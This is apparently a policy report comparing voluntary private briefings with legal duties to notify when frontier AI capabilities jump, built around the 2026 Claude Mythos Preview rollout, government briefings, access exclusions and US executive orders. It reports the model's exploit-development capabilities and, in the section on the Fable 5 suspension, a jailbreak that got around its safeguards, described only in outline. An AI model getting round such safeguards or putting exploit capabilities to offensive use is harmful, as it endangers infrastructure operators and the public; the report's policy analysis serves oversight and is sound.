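# Private Briefings and Legal Duties to Notify When Frontier AI Capabilities Jump

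## How a private briefing differs from a legal duty to notify

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and a new one sometimes has an ability that puts other people at risk. For example, a model that finds flaws in common software can help maintainers repair them, but it can also help attackers break into the banks, hospitals and water systems that run the software. The company that trains the model is usually the first to learn what it can do. In the United States, that company has mostly been free to decide what to tell governments and the operators of essential services. By contrast, laws require banks, stock exchanges and chemical makers to report certain dangers to the authorities, and regulators can punish them if they don't.

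In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from general release. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of a program to use the model defensively, that it had been in "ongoing discussions with US government officials" about what the model could do. The company chose to hold those discussions and decided when they took place.

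The Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, was in a different position when an outside party warned it in April 2021 of a possible break-in. Intruders had used a previously unknown flaw in its remote-access equipment, and the company found their malicious code at once. Regulation SCI, a federal rule on the computer systems of exchanges and similar firms, required its subsidiaries to contact the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, immediately. They also had to send an update within 24 hours, unless they could immediately judge the effect trivial. But staff didn't tell the subsidiaries' legal and compliance officials for several days, and the subsidiaries took four days to conclude that the intrusion had done almost no harm. By then SEC staff had contacted them. The SEC (2024) announced that the parent company would pay a $10 million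 penalty for the late notice, without admitting or denying the findings.

### Jumps, briefings and duties

A capability jump occurs when a new model can do something earlier models could not, and the difference is large enough to change the risks other people face. Anthropic measured one in Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a test in which the company's models tried to turn flaws in the Firefox browser, all since patched, into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model at the time, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic had not trained it for this; the ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Only a month earlier, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting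 them.

In a private briefing, a company chooses to give information to officials or selected firms, with no legal trigger, deadline or required record. A notification duty is a legal obligation to tell a named recipient about a defined matter within a set time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) attempts to distinguish the two, which are easily confused. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

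The Forum uses "information sharing" to mean a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments that runs in several directions and depends on trust. One of its examples is a developer that briefs an agency on "a novel capability". Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a designated authority after a specific event that meets set criteria, and firms generally do it because a law or an order requires it. The Forum treats incident response, which means containing and repairing the damage, as separate from both, since an office that can receive a report may have nobody able to act on it.

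A private briefing is clearly information sharing in this sense. A notification duty fits the other category less neatly, because the Forum's contrast combines whether the law compels the notice with whether anything has gone wrong yet. The Forum notes that firms can also report incidents voluntarily, and a law can compel notice of an ability before anyone has misused it. O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed stronger reporting requirements of that kind in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. The United States already had an early version under a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

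The Forum would leave near misses and other early signs of trouble to voluntary channels. It argues that companies will share less if they fear penalties or lawsuits, so a broad legal trigger could suppress the early warnings it was meant to capture. The Forum's members are the firms that a duty would bind, which is a reason to discount its argument somewhat, but the concern is reasonable. Relying on goodwill has another weakness, which is that developers can change course or act differently from one another. In *After Mythos*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls Anthropic's restraint responsible "yet ultimately voluntary", and sees little that would reliably compel the next developer to do the same.

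### Something has happened, or something has become possible

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines an AI incident as one in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to results such as physical injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or loss of property. A capability, by contrast, is something a model can do, whether or not anyone has done it. For example, Carlini and colleagues recount that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a way of taking over a computer remotely, and woke to a complete, working attack. The risk to everyone who ran the vulnerable software had risen overnight, but no one's system had been harmed, so there was no incident to report.

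The U.S. Code (2024) has a general definition of "incident" that covers an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or the systems that hold it. Its definition for the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is narrower and excludes an occurrence that "imminently, but not actually, jeopardizes" a system. The act therefore does not cover an attack that is about to succeed, much less a laboratory result showing that such attacks have become easy. CIRCIA also concerns incidents that a covered organization has itself experienced. If an attacker used an AI model to break into a power company, any report under the act would come from the power company, not the model's developer.

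Bank regulators also narrowed their rule. The version proposed by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and two other agencies covered occurrences that result in "actual or potential harm", according to the FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021). Most commenters on the definition found it too broad, and several wanted "potential" removed. The final version, published in the Federal Register as *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021), is limited to actual harm. A bank must also give notice when an incident is "reasonably likely" to disrupt its business materially, but it makes that forecast after something has already damaged a system or its data.

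Lawmakers have decent reasons for building duties around events, including cost. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that under such a system, a firm bears a reporting cost only when an adverse event occurs, and the agency can wait for reports instead of monitoring everyone.

Defining dangerous capabilities is a harder problem. O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts, many of whom volunteered that existing definitions were too vague. Under a vague definition, companies afraid of liability may report everything and swamp the recipient, while companies unsure of their legal protection may withhold information. Better testing only partly helps. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain advanced AI, points out that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that their scores are hard to translate into a level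 of risk. For example, going from 2 working attacks to 181 is a clear increase, but nobody knows how it affects the chance that a given hospital will lose its records next year.

A legal duty to notify could run from the day a model passed a specified test. That would give the deadline a definite start even if the ability built up gradually during training, so timing is a weaker objection than it first appears. Duties triggered by incidents also require judgment, as the four days at the stock exchange's subsidiaries show.

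Waiting for an event before notifying anyone loses time. O'Brien and colleagues observe that early warning is useful only while hostile actors either do not know that an ability exists or cannot get hold of a model that has it. Neither condition lasts. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. An incident report arrives only after someone has been harmed. Near misses could supply some earlier evidence, but the World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

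### Five questions for any warning

Arrangements for passing on a warning differ in many details. Five questions bring out the differences that matter most to the people at risk.

1. What triggers the notice? The trigger is the fact or event that brings a duty into force. For a US bank it is a computer-security incident that has materially disrupted the bank's business or is reasonably likely to. For a private briefing it is the company's own sense that officials ought to know.

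2. How long does the clock run, and from when? A bank has 36 hours, but they start when the bank determines that a reportable incident has occurred, which may be well after the intrusion. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that deadlines that presuppose a finished analysis produce hasty and unreliable reports. A private briefing has no clock.

3. Who receives it? The bank tells its primary federal regulator. A company giving a private briefing picks its own audience.

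4. Who must warn those exposed? A notice that stops at a regulator's desk protects nobody directly, so a good deal hangs on the onward warning, the step by which the first recipient or the notifier tells the people at risk. The bank rule contains one such step. A firm that provides services to banks must tell each affected bank as soon as possible about an incident that has disrupted those services for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to. After a private briefing, no comparable rule obliges the company or the officials to tell anyone else.

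5. What record or penalty follows? The stock exchange case ended in a formal order and a fine. A private briefing need leave no record at all, and outsiders may have only the company's word for it. The public learned from Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, for instance, that Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the launch, because Anthropic told the newsletter so.

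### CAISI, CISA and the ISACs

Three kinds of body repeatedly receive American warnings. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models. It has the expertise to understand a capability jump, but it cannot require anyone to report one. According to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a paper proposing an early warning system for frontier AI, CAISI has no mandate to receive compulsory reports of AI incidents or to enforce such reporting.

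The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps infrastructure owners defend their systems. Infrastructure owners here are organizations that own or run essential services such as power, water, health care, payments, transport or telecommunications. The statute on CISA's functions provides for the agency to share its analysis of threats with organizations outside the federal government and to give them technical help when they ask.

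Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) are membership bodies that let firms in one sector, such as banking or electricity, exchange threat warnings. They can alert many firms quickly, but a firm that has not joined may never see the warning.

O'Brien and colleagues sort the participants in a warning system into finders, who discover an ability, coordinators, who collect and pass on the evidence, and defenders, who act on it. An AI company is the obvious finder, and infrastructure owners are among the defenders, but no one is settled as the coordinator. CAISI understands models and CISA knows the infrastructure owners, yet Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, describes dealings between companies and government over Mythos as a "pickup game" with rules made up along the way. Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, blames a lack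 of standard processes, complicated law and obstacles to sharing information.

### What an infrastructure owner may lack

For the engineer who runs a water plant, "being told" can mean learning that a new capability exists, receiving findings about flaws in the plant's own systems, or getting access to the model to defend the plant. The plant may get one of these without the others.

Knowledge is the easiest to provide. Anthropic's public announcement on April 7, 2026 informed anyone who followed the news, though some partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. An owner who knows that attacks are about to get easier can install updates faster or cut unnecessary connections to the machines that control its pumps, but it still does not know where its systems are weak.

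Anthropic shares its findings by a separate route, in which human reviewers check the most serious flaws before the company reports them to the maintainers of the affected software. A utility that only runs the software may therefore hear nothing until a fix is ready. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched. For some of these, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets a company prove later what it knew without revealing it now. This secrecy is sound practice because the details would also help attackers, but for a while owners know that serious flaws exist and cannot find out whether their own systems have them.

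Access to the model lets a software owner search code that no outside researcher will examine, such as control software written in-house. A duty to notify would not provide that access, because a notice conveys only information. Anthropic gave early access to 11 launch partners, mostly large technology firms, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. When it added about 150 more in June, Anthropic acknowledged that power, water, healthcare and communications "weren't well represented" in the first group. In October it opened a three-tier access program that security teams can apply to join. Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute think tank, wants the rules for such early access made public, starting with who is eligible.

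## Claude Mythos Preview: who was briefed in April 2026

In a few weeks of testing, Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described three cases that maintainers have since fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to that machine. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several weaknesses in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to let someone with an ordinary account take over the machine.

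Anthropic's researchers were most worried by what the model did after it found a flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and join those blocks into a complete one. The paper gives this leap as one of the main reasons for the limited rollout. A company can benefit when people think its product is formidable, so an outside check is useful. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran one, and its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

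### Who learned what, and when

News of the model spread over about a month, some of it through briefings and some through the press.

- By March 29, a leak had made the model public. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described an unpublished Anthropic post, which Fortune had obtained, that called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities".
- About a week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with technology chiefs about the security of AI models and how to respond to attacks. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relies on a CNBC report, lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the heads of Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security firms.
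- Anthropic's briefing of senior US officials came at some unknown point before the release. It covered both offensive and defensive uses of the model, according to a spokesperson quoted in heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. A source in RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* adds that "key industry stakeholders" also heard in advance.
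- On April 7, Anthropic announced the model and Project Glasswing. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), a company official says that Anthropic had been briefing CISA, the Commerce Department and "a broader array of actors". The official wouldn't say whether these included the Pentagon, with which the company was feuding. A week later, Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) also named the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI.
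- Also on April 7, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of large banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) names the chiefs of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those they summoned.
- On April 9, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published information on what such models meant for security. The Bank of Canada met that country's major banks a day later.
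- On April 15, two British ministers wrote an open letter to businesses. They said that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offense" than any model their institute had tested before, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026).
- On April 28, three weeks after the announcement, California's state cybersecurity center issued a public bulletin. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) gives the release date as April 14, which is a week late.

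### The bank chiefs and the cyber agency

The Treasury meeting was the quickest instance of the warning being passed on to a group of infrastructure owners. Bessent and Powell could assemble the bank chiefs on the day of the announcement because many were already in Washington for an industry gathering. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the officials feared for the whole financial system, and that the meeting had nothing to do with the administration's dispute with Anthropic.

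Only large banks were invited, all of which regulators class as systemically important. Community banks were not invited and, unless someone told them privately, would have learned of the meeting from the press three days later.

The banks that attended could not all act on the warning in the same way. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among Glasswing's launch partners, and its chief executive was the one who couldn't attend. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that officials encouraged other large banks to use the model to look for flaws. Two weeks after the meeting, the Treasury itself was still negotiating for access to the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

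The same article reported that Anthropic had told CISA what Mythos could do, but that CISA was not among the organizations that could use it. CAISI was reportedly testing the model, and the National Security Agency was using it even though its parent, the Pentagon, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. CISA had lost over a third of its staff, but Axios could not determine whether turmoil at the agency had slowed its efforts to get the model.

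CISA received full access to Mythos Preview only around June, according to Defense One (2026), and even then the White House had set no clear parameters for using it. CISA could have passed on a general warning in April without having the model, but it could not have run the model on the products that utilities depend on to tell them which to worry about first.

### Australia: a warning without the model's name

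Anthropic briefed Australian infrastructure owners directly, and few of their American counterparts are known to have received such a briefing. The Australian news site Capital Brief reports in *Anthropic briefed critical infrastructure providers on AI threat* that the company met national service providers and warned them that attackers could use cutting-edge AI to disrupt energy, water, telecommunications, health and transport. Anthropic urged them to prepare for harder times but did not mention Mythos, which was about to arrive. The Department of Home Affairs confirmed that the meetings took place.

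The article dates the meetings only to "last week" and ties them to a visit "earlier this month". The ministers' brief in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *FOI 300524* (2026), a freedom-of-information release, lists Amodei's meeting with the prime minister during the visit for 9:30 a.m. on Wednesday, April 1. The department's *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) records that the two sides signed a cooperation agreement the same day. Since Mythos was still "imminent" when Anthropic spoke to the operators, the briefings most likely took place in the week of March 30, within days of the launch and at about the time of Vance and Bessent's call.

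It is unclear what Australia's ministers knew. Officials blacked out much of the brief before releasing it. The legible parts are mainly about investment, data centers, copyright and jobs, and do not mention Mythos. They summarize Amodei's public view that AI with much more advanced general abilities might emerge "potentially within the next few years". According to Capital Brief, Amodei did warn the government during the visit that AI posed serious cyber risks.

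In the agreement, the parties planned technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute on emerging capabilities and risks, and Anthropic announced that it would share its findings on both. The agreement was a statement of intent without legal effect, and it concerned the institute, so Anthropic broke no promise to the operators of Australia's power and water systems. But Anthropic already had such a finding when it signed, and it withheld that finding from the operators.

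Operators would have had a better reason to move quickly if Anthropic had told them that it already had a model capable of AI attacks. A warning that such attacks are coming sounds like a forecast, which a busy utility can put off acting on. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, told Axios on launch day that rivals might have comparable models in as little as six months, an estimate that would also have been useful to operators at the briefing. Still, companies routinely keep quiet about unreleased products, and the advice to prepare was sound whatever the model was called. An operator who followed the technology press could also have read about the leak.

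Operators learned more once the model was public, and Home Affairs prepared supplementary briefings for them. Libatique reports in *Australia gets AI tool too dangerous for public release* that, before June, Anthropic briefed Australia's central bank and treasury, along with 170 representatives of "Systems of National Significance", a category that includes banks, grocery chains, transport operators and health services.

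On April 22, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported in *New AI Threat Looms but Australian Firms Don't Have Access* (Ziffer, 2026) that no local bank, power provider or infrastructure agency had access to Claude Mythos Preview still. The government answered that much of the country's infrastructure relies on software from a few large providers, and that Glasswing equipped those providers to fix that software. Alastair MacGibbon, a former national cyber security adviser, objected that American technology companies do not design their products around Australian water suppliers and banks. He wanted the government to bring infrastructure owners, AI companies and security firms together.

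### Industrial suppliers, hospitals and European banks

The same dispute arose in the United States over operational technology, the hardware and software that control pumps, valves and switchgear. Makers of this technology and their trade groups complained at roundtables that Glasswing had left them out, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout*. One of the article's four anonymous sources did not think anyone had ignored the industry's needs on purpose, and said the people choosing the first participants "weren't thinking in those terms". Talks about access were under way, and American Water, one of the country's largest water utilities, had met the White House's national cyber director to discuss Mythos.

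Joshua Corman, who works on protecting water supplies at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, told a House subcommittee on May 21 that Glasswing's early access program included no industrial control system vendors (Corman, 2026, *Research-Driven Resilience*). Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic's announcement named only the launch partners. But the suppliers' complaints support it, as does Anthropic's admission in June that some sectors were underrepresented.

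Corman also gives a technical reason to doubt that fixes from the big software companies will reach equipment such as pumps. Industrial products often contain open-source components, and nobody has a good record of which products contain which components. A volunteer may repair a component within days while the same flaw remains in a controller at a water plant because the fix never reaches it.

His testimony is also relevant to hospitals, which cannot run for long without water. No hospital appears among the launch partners in the April effort, and healthcare was one of those underrepresented sectors. A hospital might have been among the unnamed participants, but the public record doesn't show one.

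Euro area supervisors were also trying to learn about the model. In mid-April, European Central Bank staff were gathering information so they could ask banks how prepared they were, using their regular contacts rather than a special meeting of bank chiefs. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to report serious incidents, but this does little to help supervisors learn about an American company's unreleased model. On April 29, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, called for an official European request for access. He told Reuters' Canepa, in *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*, that German banks understood the threat but, without the model, could not test which of their weaknesses it would find.

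These groups were left out in different ways, and the table shows what each had by the end of April. Any of them could also have benefited from patches that software makers released to everyone.

| Group | Knowledge of the capability | Findings about its own systems | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing launch partners | Yes, before the announcement | Yes, from their own scans | Yes |
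| Largest US banks | Yes, at the latest from April 7 | Only banks with access could look for themselves | JPMorgan Chase from the start, some others later |
| CISA | Yes, from Anthropic | None reported | No |
| Operational technology suppliers | Yes, from the public announcement | None reported | No |
| Australian infrastructure owners | A general warning first, the model itself only later | None reported | No |
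| Euro-area banks | Yes, from the public announcement | They could not run tests | No |
| US community banks and hospitals | Yes, if they followed the news | None reported | None publicly named |

Lack of access to the model was the most common form of exclusion. Anyone who read the news soon learned that the model existed, and Australia is the only case here where Anthropic spoke to infrastructure owners but withheld its existence from them. The middle column is the hardest to fill in, and a blank there may be due more to secrecy around unpatched flaws than to neglect.

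### Why Anthropic kept the circle small

Anthropic's main argument was that it had no safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing the model. Such safeguards are hard to build because defenders and attackers make similar requests when they look for flaws. Because it had a limited number of trusted users, the company began with those whose code the most people use. Graham told Axios that feedback from an even smaller group of early testers had been "overwhelmingly clear", and that Anthropic had never formally planned to release this version to everyone.

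Anthropic's announcement presents holding the model back as the company's own plan. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to withhold it until officials had "figured everything out". Both accounts can be true, but if Hassett is right, the decision was partly an agreement with the government. Excluded groups would need to know the terms of any such agreement to decide whether to press their case with the company or with the White House.

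The excluded parties mostly accepted that the group had to be small but objected to who was in it. Corman said the problem was not specific to Anthropic, since most cybersecurity work favors office computing and the largest enterprises. Theurer worried that companies would have to rely on state help because they could not obtain the technology themselves.

A reasonable defense of Anthropic is that access alone doesn't repair anything. Operators often can't take industrial equipment offline to update it, and much of it is old and controlled by its vendor. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, told Nextgov/FCW that companies with access would still have to decide what to fix first. But slow repairs are also a reason to start early. A browser maker can send out a patch within days, so it loses less from a late warning than the maker of a pump controller.

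The safety argument explains why Anthropic admitted few organizations better than it explains which ones it chose. A handful of controller manufacturers would not obviously have added more risk than the same number of technology firms. Anthropic also roughly quadrupled the number of organizations in June, while saying that the necessary safeguards still did not exist. Vetting takes time, and perhaps some industrial firms would have failed it in April, but the early list still seems to have depended a good deal on which organizations Anthropic already had in mind.

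### The expansion of June 2

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to its original group of roughly 50. By then the original group had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Some of the new organizations came from the underrepresented sectors, and all of them had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving the model.

Many partners were vendors whose code other organizations rely on. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Few individual utilities serve that many, so choosing partners this way favors suppliers over the organizations they supply. This is efficient, since one repaired product can protect thousands of sites. But a small water system must still wait for a supplier to find the flaw, write the patch and deliver it. Anthropic expected that "hundreds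 of thousands" of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools.

The expansion gave access to some of those who had complained. The Australian Signals Directorate welcomed the inclusion of the Australian government and private companies. But Capital Brief's *Confusion reigns as corporate Australia waits for Mythos* reports that none of the nearly 40 companies and agencies it contacted would confirm having access, and that the big four banks were among those still waiting for clarity. In Europe, the EU's cybersecurity agency and some financial market operators were reportedly included, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*.

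On April 17, The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to give some British banks access to Claude Mythos Preview within days. By June, Cyber Daily's *Australian organisations to gain access to Anthropic Mythos* (2026) was reporting that Anthropic had turned down nine major UK banks, and that OpenAI had offered them its own cybersecurity model instead. Japan accepted a similar offer from OpenAI.

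Access widened again later in the year. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a successor for vetted organizations and a sister product, Claude Fable 5.2, which adds safeguards to the same model so Anthropic can release it more broadly.

### The five questions

Anthropic itself decided to give the briefings. Jack Clark, a co-founder, said that "the government has to know about this stuff" and that the company would also talk to officials about its next models.

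No legal deadline required anyone to record when officials were briefed, so the date is hard to establish. Anthropic's spokesperson said the briefing came before "any external release", but some partners had the model weeks before April 7. If "external release" includes that early access, officials knew in March or earlier. If it means only the public launch, they may have had just a few days' notice.

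Anthropic chose whom to brief first, and officials chose who came next. As a result, the Treasury secretary met with the largest banks but not with community banks. Australia's cyber agency took two days to publish a warning, British ministers took eight, and California took three weeks to issue a bulletin. CISA had been briefing infrastructure owners on threats for years, but after Anthropic briefed it, no rule set a deadline for telling them about this one.

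The public record is also thin. Much of what is known about the American meetings comes from anonymous sources and company spokespeople, and the Australian papers are heavily redacted. Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned from Glasswing and which flaws partners had fixed, but it did not promise to list whom it had briefed or when. No regulator could fine the company for leaving Mythos out of its Australian warning, because no law had required the warning.

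## Pre-release government access in the United States

Anthropic briefed US officials about Mythos Preview by choice. Two years earlier, the Commerce Department could have demanded the company's test results.

### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that did well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. Developers had to report their training runs, who held the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and how they protected both. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behavior.

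The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to check that industry can support national defense. In a proposed rule, the department explained that makers of military equipment would want to use these models, so officials needed to know how many existed, how reliable they were and what hostile states might do with them. The act is an indirect basis for a safety rule, but it does let the government compel answers.

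The department sent developers a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, and in September it proposed quarterly reports from companies that were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 computational operations or planned to within six months. Each company would email a notice by the middle of January, April, July and October, and would then have 30 days to answer the department's questions. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters.

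This trigger was at least clear, because a company knows how much computing power it plans to use. But computing power is only a rough guide to ability. Officials would have learned from the first notice that a large model was coming, but not that it could break into a bank's computer systems until they received the red-team results. If testers had found a capability jump on April 16, the day after a notice was due, the next notice would have been due on July 15 and the answers at least 30 days later, so officials might not have learned of the finding until mid-August. Anthropic's voluntary briefing was probably much faster.

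The proposed rule also did not require officials to alert infrastructure owners, and the act generally bars the government from publishing what companies submit.

The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. His administration called the reporting requirement overly burdensome (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

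### CAISI's testing agreements

After that, officials could examine an unreleased model only if its developer let them. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements that gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, a month after the Mythos announcement, bringing the number of companies to five.

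The agreements improved on the old duty by letting CAISI's staff try the model themselves instead of relying on the company's account of its tests, but they were weaker in other respects. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing or cover every frontier company.

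CAISI had nevertheless been publishing some of its findings. In June, the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office referred to reports of a directive to stop publishing them. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, linked the directive to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some test results could help an attacker, but hospitals and water companies have few independent sources on what a new model can do, and CAISI was one of them.

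### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 less than two weeks after he postponed a ceremony for it. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he had worried a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that industry representatives had objected that a longer review period would slow their releases. The final order allowed 30 days for review and added a clause that bars interpreting it as authorizing mandatory licensing.

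The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directed agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model", based on its advanced cyber capabilities. The developer could then give the government access to the model and work with officials to select "trusted partners" who would get it early. The order does not call for the developer's own test results, which were central to the 2023 duty.

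News reports, including PBS's, described the access as lasting up to a month before a model's public release. Under the order, the government gets access up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", which is an earlier point. With Mythos Preview, the government would have had access before the first partners got the model, weeks ahead of the public launch. The order sets no minimum period of access.

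The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA lead the work. They consult the Commerce Department through NIST, and the order doesn't mention CAISI. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmarking process. The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't list infrastructure owners among the recipients.

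Two other provisions do concern infrastructure owners. CISA had 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would help them get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of these owners. No organizations of this kind were publicly known to have access to Mythos Preview in April. The Treasury also had 30 days to form a voluntary clearinghouse through which AI companies and infrastructure owners would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The White House later launched a program for this work called Gold Eagle, which The Next Web describes as the companion to the model reviews.

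Either provision could help a small utility substantially, though in July the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how the agencies would pay for them. The order does not require anyone to share findings about a model's capabilities with those at risk. For example, if the NSA concludes that a model can break into water systems, the order does not require anyone to tell the people who run them.

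### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a much stronger power, export control. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of the more restricted Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received a directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by switching the models off for every customer. Organizations using Mythos 5 for defense therefore lost access.

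The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The consultancy RANE (2026) wrote that the directive reportedly came after Amazon shared a report with the administration, and that the White House worried about China gaining access. If so, one company's private briefing about another company's model triggered the directive. Anthropic had to work out which report had prompted it.

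Anthropic played down the finding. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. Outsiders can't check these claims without seeing the evidence, and Anthropic had an interest in getting its product back on sale.

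The government had also helped test Fable before its release. Anthropic said that it, US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards. None found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks, and Anthropic had warned at launch that narrower ones would exist. Early access therefore gave Anthropic little assurance about what officials would tolerate after the release.

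Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security, and access returned on July 1, after 19 days. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it wanted that power to come from a statute with a clear and transparent process.

### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI was preparing a similar model, GPT-5.6, and had been previewing it to officials for about a month. Chief executive Sam Altman discussed it at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company thought it might have to release the model in stages, but it did not expect to need government approval for each customer.

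On June 25, Altman told staff in a memo that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the request, according to Quartz (2026). The next day, OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies.

The company's public statements were softer than Altman's memo. Its blog post said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It told reporters that it supplied names and officials gave feedback, which leaves open whether officials could veto a customer. The memo suggests they could, and Axios reported that the government had approved the participating companies.

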